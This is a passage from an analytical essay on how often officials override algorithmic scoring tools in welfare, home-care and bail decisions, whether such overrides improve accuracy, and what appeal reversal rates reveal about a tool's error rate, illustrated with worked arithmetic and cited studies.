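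People in the third profile could use few of the programmes that help people find work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018) found that the system also gave people no right of appeal. The main protection against a wrong profile was therefore a clerk's willingness to change it. Clerks are usually reported to have changed fewer than one profile in a hundred in the early years.

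*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), by the same two researchers, uses interviews, documents and statistics to examine why clerks who were critical of the tool were so reluctant to overrule it. It points to an ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, local managers and working conditions. Some clerks also worked around the tool without openly correcting it.

That last finding makes the official rate hard to interpret. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, clerks openly change the profiles of five and move 60 others into a better profile by choosing different answers. The official departure rate would be 0.5 per cent, although clerks had rejected 6.5 per cent of the results. Australia's aged care assessors have the same incentive.

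Officials departed from the scores of two Spanish tools at similarly low rates, though the figures are rough and date from around 2020. Prison staff in Catalonia reportedly disagreed about 3 per cent of the time with RisCanvi, which rates the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Police reportedly changed about 5 per cent of the ratings from VioGén, which estimates the danger to women who report a violent partner. But officers could only raise a VioGén rating, not lower it, so the 5 per cent excludes cases where an officer thought the rating was too high. Spain has since introduced a second version of VioGén.

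The departure rate can also change because the agency has changed the tool. In 2017, US immigration authorities removed "release" from the recommendations that their detention risk tool could make. Officers could then no longer depart from the tool by detaining someone it had recommended for release. Departures of that kind would disappear from the statistics even if officers were no more willing to follow the tool than before.

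### Five reasons for a low rate

A low rate may simply mean that the tool is usually right. It may also come from automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation without noticing or considering available evidence that it is wrong. Or officials may see the mistake and sign anyway, because they fear blame, have no time or know what their manager wants. These explanations call for different remedies (training does nothing for a clerk who already knows that the profile is wrong), and the rate alone cannot tell them apart. The following evidence could help:

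| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The tool is usually right | Officials who decide without seeing the output mostly reach the same result |
| Automation bias | Officials with enough time follow a deliberately wrong output, and afterwards say they saw no problem |
| Fear of blame | Departures run mostly in the direction that nobody gets blamed for |
| Workload | Departures become rarer when caseloads rise and recover when they fall |
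| Management pressure | The rate changes suddenly after a memo or a new manager, with the same kind of clients |

An agency could run the first test at little expense by giving its officers 200 old files and hiding the output in half of them. Suppose officers who see the output depart from it in 3 per cent of files, while those who don't see it reach a different decision from the output in 30 per cent. Some of that gap is ordinary disagreement, since two officers who don't see the output will not always agree with each other either. But if two such officers disagree in only 10 per cent of files, seeing the output changes decisions by much more than removing random differences would.

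Research on automation bias should be applied with care here because much of it, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, concerns pilots, medical diagnosis and control rooms, where a person can usually check the facts. When the task is to predict what someone will do, researchers have more often found the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Setting home-care hours involves both facts that can be checked, such as how much help Ms A needs in the bath today, and predictions, such as whether she will manage for a year on 14 hours.

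Experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people defer to algorithms more than to human experts. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in either the first experiment, with about 600 people, or the second, with about 900. These results do not show that people resist bad advice, since they may follow a computer and an expert equally often when both are wrong.

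The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, whichever source it came from, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence. They did not find it in a third experiment, with about 1,300 civil servants, which took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many families, often from minorities, of childcare benefit fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The evidence for selective adherence is therefore weaker for officials than for the public.

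Selective adherence would matter for hearings because an average can hide it. If officers add hours for 8 of 100 applicants from one group and 2 of 100 from another with the same needs, the overall rate is an unremarkable 5 per cent. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's 2019 work on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable pattern in Allegheny County, where the tool did not significantly change the racial gap.

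For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line officials about how they used algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgment, some avoided it, and few deferred to it. Interviews are better for learning how officials think than for measuring what they do, because someone who signs whatever the computer produces may not realise it or may not want to admit it. Still, her results and the Allegheny figures are evidence that people who see a score do not always follow it.

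### When a computer drafts the hearing officer's decision

Nevada has been developing a system that would recommend decisions in unemployment benefit appeals after the hearing, whereas home-care formulas produce a number before it. In these appeals, a hearing officer called a referee takes evidence and writes a decision. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the new system works by having software transcribe the Zoom hearing. A Google system then compares the transcript with state and federal law and earlier cases and recommends a decision. The referee is supposed to verify the system's findings and the law it cites.

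State officials approved the contract in August 2024. They hoped to launch the system within several months, Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported, but the launch took much longer. In its award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation said the system had cut turnaround times by up to 75 per cent and made decisions more consistent. It gave no accuracy figures and did not say how often referees rejected a draft. It also credited the Department of Justice with confirming its timeliness, although the Department of Labor sets the standards for unemployment appeals.

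In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the department was still testing the system on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks. The system had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed some of the documents, but the department's director, Christopher Sewell, said these problems had been fixed. The 75 per cent figure may therefore describe tests, or some other improvement, and is poor evidence about live cases. As of late 2026, there seem to be no public figures on live decisions, and it is unclear whether the system launched on schedule.

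The contract required the system to be right nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. Suppose that it just meets this standard and that referees reject 2 per cent of the drafts. Out of 1,000 appeals, about 100 drafts are wrong. Even if all 20 rejections are justified, referees have signed at least

100 − 20 = 80

wrong decisions. A rejection rate well below the known error rate is therefore a clear warning sign, and Nevada could check for it as soon as it had a few hundred cases.

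How carefully referees read the drafts will depend on time. A department spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that human review might add 10 to 30 minutes to the five minutes that the system needs, for a total of 15 to 35. Without the system, a decision takes from ten minutes to several hours. The simplest cases would therefore become slower, and most of the saving would come from complicated cases, which are also the hardest to check properly. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents people in these hearings, told Gizmodo that the state would get the savings it wanted "only … if the review is very cursory". She is right that a referee who rereads the whole transcript will save very little time, but her claim is slightly too strong, since typing up a decision takes time even when the referee knows what it should be.

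Disagreeing also takes more work. Under the plan Sewell described in 2024, a referee who accepts the draft signs it, while one who doesn't must revise it, and the department then investigates the difference. These investigations are a good way to find faults in the software, but a referee with a pile of cases may feel personally investigated.

Nevada's referees have one big advantage over an officer who receives a figure of 14 hours from a home-care formula, because they were at the hearing and can compare every sentence of the draft with what they heard. An invented fact should stand out, but a missing one is harder to catch because a draft that leaves out a doctor's letter can still read well. If the referee misses the omission, a judge may not be able to correct it. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, pointed out that the reviewing court cannot substitute its own view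 of the facts for the referee's. This deference makes much less sense if the referee skimmed a summary of the facts instead of finding them.

### When an unused power is no power

A state might tell a court that an output is only advice even if officials never depart from it. *Accardi v. Shaughnessy*, a 1954 U.S. Supreme Court case, suggests how someone could challenge that claim. Joseph Accardi, whom the government wanted to deport, had asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to let him stay. He alleged that the Attorney General had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" with his name on it, and that the Board had refused him because of the list. The Court held that the regulations required the Board to use its own judgment, and that Accardi should have a chance to prove it had not. He lost at the resulting hearing after the Board members testified that they had made up their own minds.

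The principle helps Ms A, but the ending shows that it is hard to use. Few officials will testify that they sign whatever the computer produces, and many who sign this way sincerely believe they consider each case, so statistics may be more useful than testimony. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a federal judge in New York ordered the local immigration office to stop what appeared to be a policy of detaining almost everyone, although the law called for individual decisions. Officers there had once released nearly half the people the risk tool rated low risk, but after mid-2017 they released about 3 per cent.

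A low rate should not be enough by itself, because the tool may be good. What matters is how the rate compares with the number of people who ought to get a departure, and sometimes the state has supplied that number, as Idaho's analyst did when he estimated that up to 10 per cent might need more. If that were true of the people in an officer's next 50 hearings, the chance that none of them needed more would be

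0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. An officer who granted nothing in those 50 cases would have some explaining to do. If only 1 per cent needed more, the chance would be about 60 per cent, and her record would prove nothing.

Other evidence could make up for a missing estimate. A memo telling officers to accept the output would be close to conclusive. So would evidence that officers did not know they could reject it, or a set of cases in which people proved exactly what the rule for departures requires and still lost without being given reasons. A sudden fall, like the one in West Virginia's home-care programme, also deserves an explanation when neither the tool nor the people have changed.

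If the evidence is strong enough, a court should treat the output as binding, even if the agency calls it advisory. The state would then have to defend its formula as a rule or let its officers start using their judgment. Ms A cannot gather this evidence alone because she sees only one of the agency's thousands of decisions. She can ask the agency how many people requested more hours than the formula gave them last year and how many got them. An agency that relies on its officers' freedom to depart from the formula should be able to answer. If it has never counted, a court has little reason to accept that officers have that freedom in practice.

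## Whether departures from the score improve decisions

A hearing officer who can add hours for Ms A's seizures can also add hours for people who don't need them, or refuse hours to people who do. An agency that wants to keep the score binding can argue that departures from it do more harm than good, and can cite about seventy years of research, much of which reflects very poorly on human judgment.

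### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks the case over and makes a judgment. In statistical prediction, a fixed formula turns the facts into an answer, which is the same whoever applies it. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, and the formulas nearly always did at least as well as the experts.

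In one early comparison, hospital staff and a formula each predicted how psychiatric patients would respond to shock therapy. The formula did much better, even though some of its inputs were impressions like those the staff formed. Apparently the staff were good at observing patients but worse at combining their observations into a prediction. An agency could say the same about Ms A's nurse to explain why it wants the nurse's ratings but not the nurse's estimate of hours.

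Later research mostly supported this. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. The formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl, in a preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reports that no more than 5 per cent of 136 studies favoured the clinician. Many of the rest were close to ties, which still favours using the formula if it is cheaper.

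A little arithmetic shows why experts find this contest so hard. Suppose 100 patients look identical on paper and 70 of them will recover. A formula that predicts recovery for all of them is right 70 times. An expert who knows the 70 per cent figure, and tries to pick out the 30 who won't recover without any real clue to who they are, will be right about

100 × (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 58

times. To beat the formula, the expert has to know something useful that isn't on the paper.

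Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that Meehl's result should hold only when there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and people judge the predictions only on average. Ms A's case fails the second condition because nobody has entered her seizures anywhere.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself allowed an exception for facts that are too rare to be included in a formula, but that anyone can check and that have an obvious effect. Suppose a formula gives a professor a nine in ten chance of going to the cinema tonight. If he has just broken his leg, no sensible person would stick with the formula.

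The broken leg is the clearest case of poor fit, since it settles whether the person will go to the cinema. Ms A's seizures are a slightly weaker case. A neurologist can confirm them, and they show that 14 hours is too few, but they don't show whether she needs 20 or 30.

In a 1989 article in *Science*, Meehl and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, warned that clinicians who may override a formula whenever they like tend to find too many exceptions. Some of these exceptions rest on facts that the formula has already counted. In *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten found that US federal probation officers cited drug or alcohol problems in 35 per cent of their discretionary changes to people's risk levels, although the risk tool already scored those problems. A hearing officer who added hours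 for Ms A's trouble with walking would also be counting a fact twice.

Bail judges often depart from a score for a similar reason. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* found that judges tend to penalise criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool does. That might be wise if the tool's weights are wrong. But a judge who departs for this reason disagrees with how the formula treats everyone, and has not discovered anything special about the defendant in front of her.

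### Probation officers who raised the risk level

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) is a larger study of 259,571 people on federal supervision. The tool puts each person at one of four risk levels. Officers changed the level for 10.6 per cent of them, nearly always upwards. The researchers then checked who was arrested within two years.

Accuracy here is how often a person who was arrested had a higher level than a person who wasn't, with ties counting half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. Among the people whose levels the officers changed, the tool's original levels scored 0.67 and the officers' levels scored 0.56.

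That comparison is a bit unfair to the officers. Nearly half of the changes fell under a policy on sex offences, and officers moved almost everyone covered by it to the highest level, which is more like applying a second, cruder formula than using judgment. When officers made changes for their own reasons, accuracy fell only from 0.67 to 0.63, though they still did worse than the tool.

Closer supervision might also have prevented some arrests, which would make a justified increase look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15 per cent under both sets of levels. But the two rates had to match, because both sets describe the same people.

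### Sixty-two bail judges

The strongest evidence against discretion comes from a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, where an algorithm recommends whether to release or detain each defendant before trial and the judge may ignore it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges. They counted a release as a failure if the defendant missed court or was arrested again.

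Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the shift system, which assigned judges to defendants more or less at random. They used the cases of judges who released nearly everyone to estimate how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone did not count against a judge. If a judge released 80 people out of 100, the comparison was with the 80 whom the algorithm ranked safest.

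On average, the judges' overrides raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent could have done better by flipping a coin.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. When surveyed, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems, which the algorithm did not use, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and they detained more low-risk people after a case in which another defendant was arrested for serious violence while on release.

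It would be hard to give the power to override only to the judges who use it well. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably, and they resembled their colleagues in politics and experience, except that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, also cautions that 62 judges is a small sample.

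Public scrutiny doesn't seem to improve decisions much either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges followed recommendations to detain much more often just before they stood for re-election, but misconduct by defendants changed little.

Evidence from medicine is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research on a heart rhythm disorder in which most departures from the treatment guidelines had no measurable justification. They also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

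### Kentucky, Wisconsin and Utah

Megan Stevenson's 2018 study used more than a million Kentucky criminal cases to examine a 2011 law that made judges consider a risk score when setting bail. Judges changed their bail decisions at first but drifted back to their old habits, and the share of people released rose only slightly. Missed court dates and new arrests also rose. The study is good evidence that a tool that works in theory may achieve little when judges can depart from it. But it measured the effects of the law as a whole, so it doesn't show how many of the departures were mistakes.

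The best evidence on the judges' side is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The county's judge received a score from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool based on age and criminal history, in about half of 1,891 bail hearings, chosen at random. The tool recommended either cash bail or release on a signature. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) counted a decision as wrong if the judge demanded cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released on a signature someone who then missed court or committed a crime.

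With the score in hand, the judge agreed with the tool about 5.6 percentage points more often but was no more accurate. Following the tool automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, significantly so for missed court dates and violent crime. (A language model also did worse than the judge, though models have improved a great deal since.)

This result can be partly reconciled with the findings on the 62 judges, because the studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared how well the judges and the algorithm ranked people. In Wisconsin, the tool was stricter than the judge. In the hearings without a score, it would have recommended cash bail in 36.5 per cent of cases, and the judge required it in 25.2 per cent. When most people behave well after release, a lenient judge will make fewer mistakes by this count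 than a strict tool, even with no special insight into anyone. The tool might have done better with a higher threshold for recommending cash bail.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes another randomised trial of the same tool, covering 9,855 cases in Utah, where judges were stricter than the tool. Judges required cash bail against the tool's recommendation in 52.7 per cent of all cases when they did not see the score, and in 46.1 per cent when they did. When judges saw the score, 14.8 per cent of the people for whom they required cash bail against its recommendation were arrested again, compared with 11.8 per cent of those they released as the tool recommended. The judges may have identified slightly riskier people, but about 85 per cent of those people were not arrested again, and these raw figures can't show what any of them would have done without bail.

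### When overriding helps

Overrides are worth having if the gain from the errors they correct exceeds the loss from the sound outputs they spoil:

errors corrected × average gain > sound outputs spoiled × average loss

Suppose three offices each handle 1,000 home-care awards, of which 100 are wrong by ten hours a week each. Overriding a sound award makes it wrong by three hours a week. The first office forbids overrides, the second lets officials override whenever they want, and the third lets them override only if they identify a fact that the form leaves out and get proof of it.

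| | No overrides | Free hand | Proven facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0 | 120 | 40 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Sound awards spoiled | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong awards at the end | 100 | 140 | 80 |
| Total error in hours a week | 1,000 | 840 | 730 |

The office where officials can override the score freely ends up with more wrong awards than the office with no overrides. It still passes the test, because its overrides correct 40 awards by 10 hours each, a gain of 400 hours, and spoil 80 awards by 3 hours each, a loss of 240 hours. If each spoiled award were out by 6 hours instead, the loss would be 480 hours and the overrides would make things worse overall. Two-thirds of the overrides are mistakes in either case, so an agency can't judge its override policy by counting mistakes alone.

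Requiring proof makes the third office the best of the three in this example, although it corrects fewer errors than the second. A stricter standard of proof could worsen its result. If officials there demanded so much evidence that they corrected only five errors and introduced none, the total would be 950 hours, barely better than with no overrides.

### No later event shows what Ms A needed

Nobody could fill in that table for a real home-care programme, because nobody knows which awards are wrong. Researchers studying bail can look up whether a defendant was arrested. If Ms A falls in the bath with 14 hours of care, she may have had too little help or bad luck. If she never falls with 36 hours, 24 might have been enough. Angelova and colleagues say their method suits bail because judges there have a single, measurable goal, and that it is hard to use in sentencing, where judges may pursue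 several. Home care also has several goals, including safety, independence and cost.

Even when an event can be measured, predicting it may not settle what to do. As Imai and colleagues point out, a risk score predicts what will happen if the judge doesn't intervene, but not how much difference intervening would make. One person will stay out of trouble with or without bail, and another only with it. Similarly, if two people have equally severe memory problems, ten more hours of care may greatly improve one person's life and hardly affect the other's.

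This weakens both the case against discretion in home care and the agency's case for its formula. Researchers could show that Meehl's formulas predicted better than experts because they could check the predictions against what happened. An agency that has never checked its awards this way, like Idaho's, can't claim the same record for its own tool.

The agency's one good answer is that a formula fitted to past awards might be more consistent than the staff who made them. Angelova and colleagues found something similar with judges. They built a model that imitated the weaker judges' decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm, and it did better than the judges themselves, apparently because their reactions to everything else were mostly noise. Consistency has value, as the Australian department argues, but it doesn't help someone whose condition the past awards ignored.

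Sometimes an official has a good reason to depart from an accurate prediction. Young people reoffend more often, so a risk tool may recommend longer sentences for them, but many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research on Virginia, where young people would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the risk tool. The judges' departures prevented some of that increase. If a study scored the judges only on how well they predicted crime, some of those departures would count as mistakes.

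The officials in these studies also worked very differently from a hearing officer. The 62 bail judges usually decided from a report before the hearing began, and the hearings lasted less than five minutes. Utah's judges decided from written documents, with no statement from the defendant or a lawyer. Officials who decide this quickly can end up following a crude rule. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a study in which a simple decision tree with a few cues could accurately reproduce British bail decisions.

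Ms A's hearing officer would read the neurologist's letter, hear the agency's reply that the bands already allow for needs like hers, and write down reasons. This should expose many supposed exceptions that the tool already accounts for. An officer who has to write "I am adding hours because she has trouble walking" may notice that the form already asks about walking. The Wisconsin judge, who did well, decided at a live hearing, which suggests that hearings may help, but the strictness of the tool may explain that result just as easily. There seems to be no comparable trial in home care or disability benefits, so we can only guess how accurate reasoned rulings are there.

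### Green's case against human oversight

Governments often answer criticism of a tool by promising that a person will make the final decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that take this approach, including laws and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by a computer, others stress the official's discretion, and a few call for "meaningful" review.

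Green thinks these policies fail because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably fix this. He acknowledges that the Allegheny County screeners caught many faulty scores, but thinks most of the evidence points the other way. Promising oversight then does harm, because it reassures the public about a tool that nobody should be using.

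Green's example is the Loomis case, where Wisconsin's highest court relied on judges' discretion to guard against bad risk scores. The court hoped the scores would improve sentences, but it upheld Loomis's sentence because the scores had not affected it. Green points out that scores can't improve sentences if they aren't allowed to change them. If the court doubted the tool, it should have examined it more closely.

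Oversight also shifts blame from the people who choose a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy detective work, though he admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The people who chose the system were far more responsible than the detective. Green would require an agency to justify its tool in writing, produce evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using the tool.

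This argument is persuasive for formula errors such as the wrong memory weight, which the agency ought to correct for everyone. Green's remedy works less well for broken-leg cases. He argues that an agency whose tool ignores something essential should add it or stop using the tool. The agency could add a question about seizures, but no form can cover every rare condition. If it scrapped the tool, it would have to rely on human judgment, which Green's own evidence gives it reason to distrust.

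He also defines oversight as judgment made when the algorithm produces its result, which is quite different from an appeal. He discusses later review, and fairly objects that it is slow and puts the burden on the person already harmed. But when he predicts that reviewers will usually make the decision worse, he relies on studies of people using scores to make initial decisions, and those studies have all the limits just described.

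Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only purpose of a hearing. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* notes that people may value individual justice for moral reasons and because they see it as more legitimate. Ms A can tell someone with power over her care what her nights are like, and that person has to answer her with reasons and sign the decision. The figures above don't measure this. Green accepts part of the point. He reports that people find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, and he agrees that ethical judgments about individuals need a person.

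But the reply holds only if the hearing officer can act on what she hears. If she listens to Ms A for an hour and must then approve 14 hours anyway, listening has some value, but not much. The agency can still tell the next court that everyone gets a hearing, which is the false comfort that worries Green.

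## What reversals on appeal show about a tool's accuracy

Nobody can look up how many hours of care Ms A really needed, so people who argue about assessment tools often cite the number of appeals instead. HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Australia's aged care minister, Sam Rae, defended the algorithm that sets home-care funding by citing 800 review requests out of more than 180,000 assessments. The Mallee (2026) reports that Anne Webster, a rural MP, took the same 800 requests as proof of "a systemic failure". Both treated the number of appeals as a guide to the number of mistakes, but it is a poor guide.

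### The same reversal rate from two very different tools

The reversal rate is the share of decided appeals in which the person wins a change. The error rate is the share of all decisions, appealed or not, that are wrong. Getting from one to the other takes four more numbers:

- a₁, the chance that someone appeals a wrong decision
- a₀, the chance that someone appeals a right one
- r₁, the chance that an appeal against a wrong decision succeeds
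- r₀, the chance that an appeal against a right decision succeeds

If e is the error rate, then a share e·a₁ of all decisions are wrong and go to appeal, and a share (1 − e)·a₀ are right and go to appeal. Multiply each share by its chance of success, divide by all the appeals, and the result is the reversal rate R:

R = (e·a₁·r₁ + (1 − e)·a₀·r₀) / (e·a₁ + (1 − e)·a₀)

Two hypothetical states have equally good reviewers, who reverse 90 per cent of the wrong decisions that reach them and 20 per cent of the right ones. In the first state, the tool gets 5 per cent of cases wrong, and 20 per cent of the people with a wrong decision appeal. In the second, it gets 30 per cent wrong, but only 2.46 per cent of those people appeal, perhaps because their letters give only a number of hours. In both states, 1 per cent of people with a right decision appeal.

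| Per 100,000 decisions | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Appeals against them | 1,000 | 738 |
| Successful ones | 900 | 664 |
| Right decisions | 95,000 | 70,000 |
| Appeals against them | 950 | 700 |
| Successful ones | 190 | 140 |
| Reversal rate | 1,090 ÷ 1,950 = 56% | 804 ÷ 1,438 = 56% |
| Wrong decisions left standing | 4,100 | 29,336 |

The second state leaves seven times as many people with the wrong hours. It also gets fewer appeals, which its minister could cite as another success.

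One can work backwards some of the way. If r₁ and r₀ are known, the share of appealed decisions that were wrong is

(R − r₀) / (r₁ − r₀) = (0.56 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) ≈ 0.51

or about half, in both states. Going from there to the error rate requires the ratio of a₁ to a₀, meaning how much likelier people are to appeal when they have been wronged. It is 20 in the first state and about 2.5 in the second. An agency can't read this ratio off its appeal records, because the people who didn't appeal aren't in them.

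A low ratio is likely when the tool's workings are hard to see. Open Forum points out that older Australians often don't know the reasoning behind the score that set their funding. Someone in that position may appeal because she is unhappy with the amount, and her unhappiness is only loosely related to whether the amount is wrong.

The formula also leaves out the mistakes that give people too many hours. If Ms A needs 24 hours and the tool gives her 36, she will not appeal.

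### Priest and Klein on the cases that reach judgment

The classic account of why decided cases are unrepresentative is George Priest and Benjamin Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). It concerns ordinary lawsuits, in which a court finds for the plaintiff if the facts are strong enough to meet a legal standard. Each side estimates beforehand how strong the facts are. When the facts are well above or below the standard, both sides expect the same winner and settle to save the cost of a trial. When the facts are close to the standard, small errors in these estimates can leave both sides expecting to win, and those cases go to court.

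Cases close to the legal standard fall about evenly on either side of it, so plaintiffs should win about half of them, wherever the standard is set and whatever share of all disputes plaintiffs deserve to win. Suppose a legislature lowers the threshold for 24 hours of care from 11 points to 8. Many more people qualify, but the close disputes are now around 8 points, and claimants may still win about half of them.

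The plaintiffs' success rate approaches fifty per cent only when both sides predict outcomes very accurately and have equal amounts at stake. A defendant that fears a bad precedent will settle more of the cases it might lose, which lowers the plaintiffs' success rate.

Home-care hearings fit the theory badly. Agencies rarely bargain over hours, and claimants who can't see the tool's weights can predict little about the outcome. Reversal rates in several of these programmes are 80 or 90 per cent, far above half. But the theory's more general point still applies, because the parties decide which cases reach a decision. If 60 of 100 appeals clearly ought to succeed, an agency that fights them all loses 60, for a reversal rate of 60 per cent. If it concedes 50 of those 60 before the hearing and counts only hearings, it loses 10 out of 50 and can report 20 per cent, even though the same people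 get the same hours.

### When the reviewer can correct only the answers

The chance of success, r₁, depends on what the reviewer has the power to do. A reviewer who must accept the tool's output can still correct a wrong answer entered into the tool, but r₁ is close to zero for any other mistake, however good the evidence.

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 decisions. In 100 of them an assessor entered a wrong answer, and in another 2,000 the answers are right but the formula gives the wrong hours. One in ten of the people with a wrong decision appeals, and so does one in a hundred of the other 7,900:

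10 + 200 + 79 = 289 appeals

A reviewer bound by the tool's output corrects nine of the ten wrong answers and leaves everything else alone, so the reversal rate is 9 out of 289, or 3 per cent. The agency can announce that 97 per cent of its decisions survived independent review, although 21 per cent of all its decisions are wrong. If the same reviewer could override the output, and nine in ten of the people the formula assessed wrongly also won, the rate would be 189 out of 289, or 65 per cent, with the same tool and the same appeals. A low reversal rate from a bound reviewer is therefore no evidence that the formula is sound.

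Britain has a version of this on a large scale. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a benefit for disabled people. An official, usually relying on a health professional's report, picks the statement that best describes how the claimant manages each of a list of activities, such as preparing food or washing. Each statement carries a fixed number of points, and it takes 8 points to get the standard rate and 12 to get the enhanced one. A tribunal can pick different statements, but the points and thresholds are in regulations and it has to use them. So the tribunals can overturn tens of thousands of decisions without once testing whether 8 is a sensible threshold. (People make the PIP decisions. The points are just a sum.)

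PIP also shows how much a reversal rate depends on the denominator. Around 2019, British ministers often pointed out that claimants had appealed about 10 per cent of all PIP decisions and overturned about 5 per cent. At the same time, tribunals were finding for the claimant in nearly three-quarters of the PIP cases they heard. Both sets of figures were correct. Many appeals never reached a hearing, because the claimant gave up or the department changed its decision first.

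### Reversals when the tool was right

An appeal can succeed even if the first decision was correct on the evidence available at the time. Ms A might bring a neurologist's letter that didn't exist when the nurse visited. Her condition might have got worse during the months of waiting. The agency might send no witness, leaving the officer with only her account. Or the officer might apply a different standard than the agency did.

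In Britain, changes in a claimant's circumstances after a PIP decision cannot explain its reversal, because the tribunal may not take them into account. It can still consider new evidence about the claimant's condition on the date of the decision, and convincing testimony from claimants has been a common reason for reversal. Such reversals may mean that the first assessor asked bad questions, or that some people explain themselves better to a panel than to an assessor filling in a form.

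In New York's home-care hearings, the different standard matters most. Private insurers run most long-term home care under the state's Medicaid programme. To cut someone's hours, an insurer generally has to show that the person's condition or circumstances have changed, or that the earlier award was a mistake. *Mis-Managed Care*, a 2016 report by advocates, reviewed about a thousand hearing decisions on such cuts from the second half of 2015 and found that people kept their hours in roughly nine out of ten.

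This is strong evidence that the insurers were cutting hours without adequate grounds, but much weaker evidence about the accuracy of the assessments. If someone has had 40 hours a week for years and a careful new assessment supports 30, the insurer still loses unless it can show what changed. Nurses filled in a standard state questionnaire, but the insurers used their own staff and methods to turn the answers into hours, so no single formula made these cuts.

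### Australia's 606 finished reviews

The figures for Australia's home-care tool come closest to statistics about an algorithm, because reviewers, like the original officials, can't depart from the tool's funding level. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that by early June 2026 the department had received 989 requests for review and finished 606. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and the department found that another 102 had no legal standing.

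Those four numbers add up to 541, which leaves 65 finished reviews without a reported outcome. Here is what the 132 changes come to, depending on what one divides by:

| Out of | Number | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that ended in a decision either way | 224 | 59% |
| All finished reviews | 606 | 22% |
| All requests | 989 | 13% |
| Assessments by late March | over 180,000 | under 0.1% |

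The first row is the reversal rate in the usual sense, assuming that nearly all the changes favoured the applicant. With the missing 65 included, the rate could be anywhere from 46 per cent, if the department affirmed them all, to 68 per cent, if it changed them all.

SBS News' *Never seen anything so complicated* reports that Mark Butler, the health minister, told reporters the number of changed decisions was "vanishingly small". He was right if the last row is the denominator, but most reviews that reached a decision led to a change.

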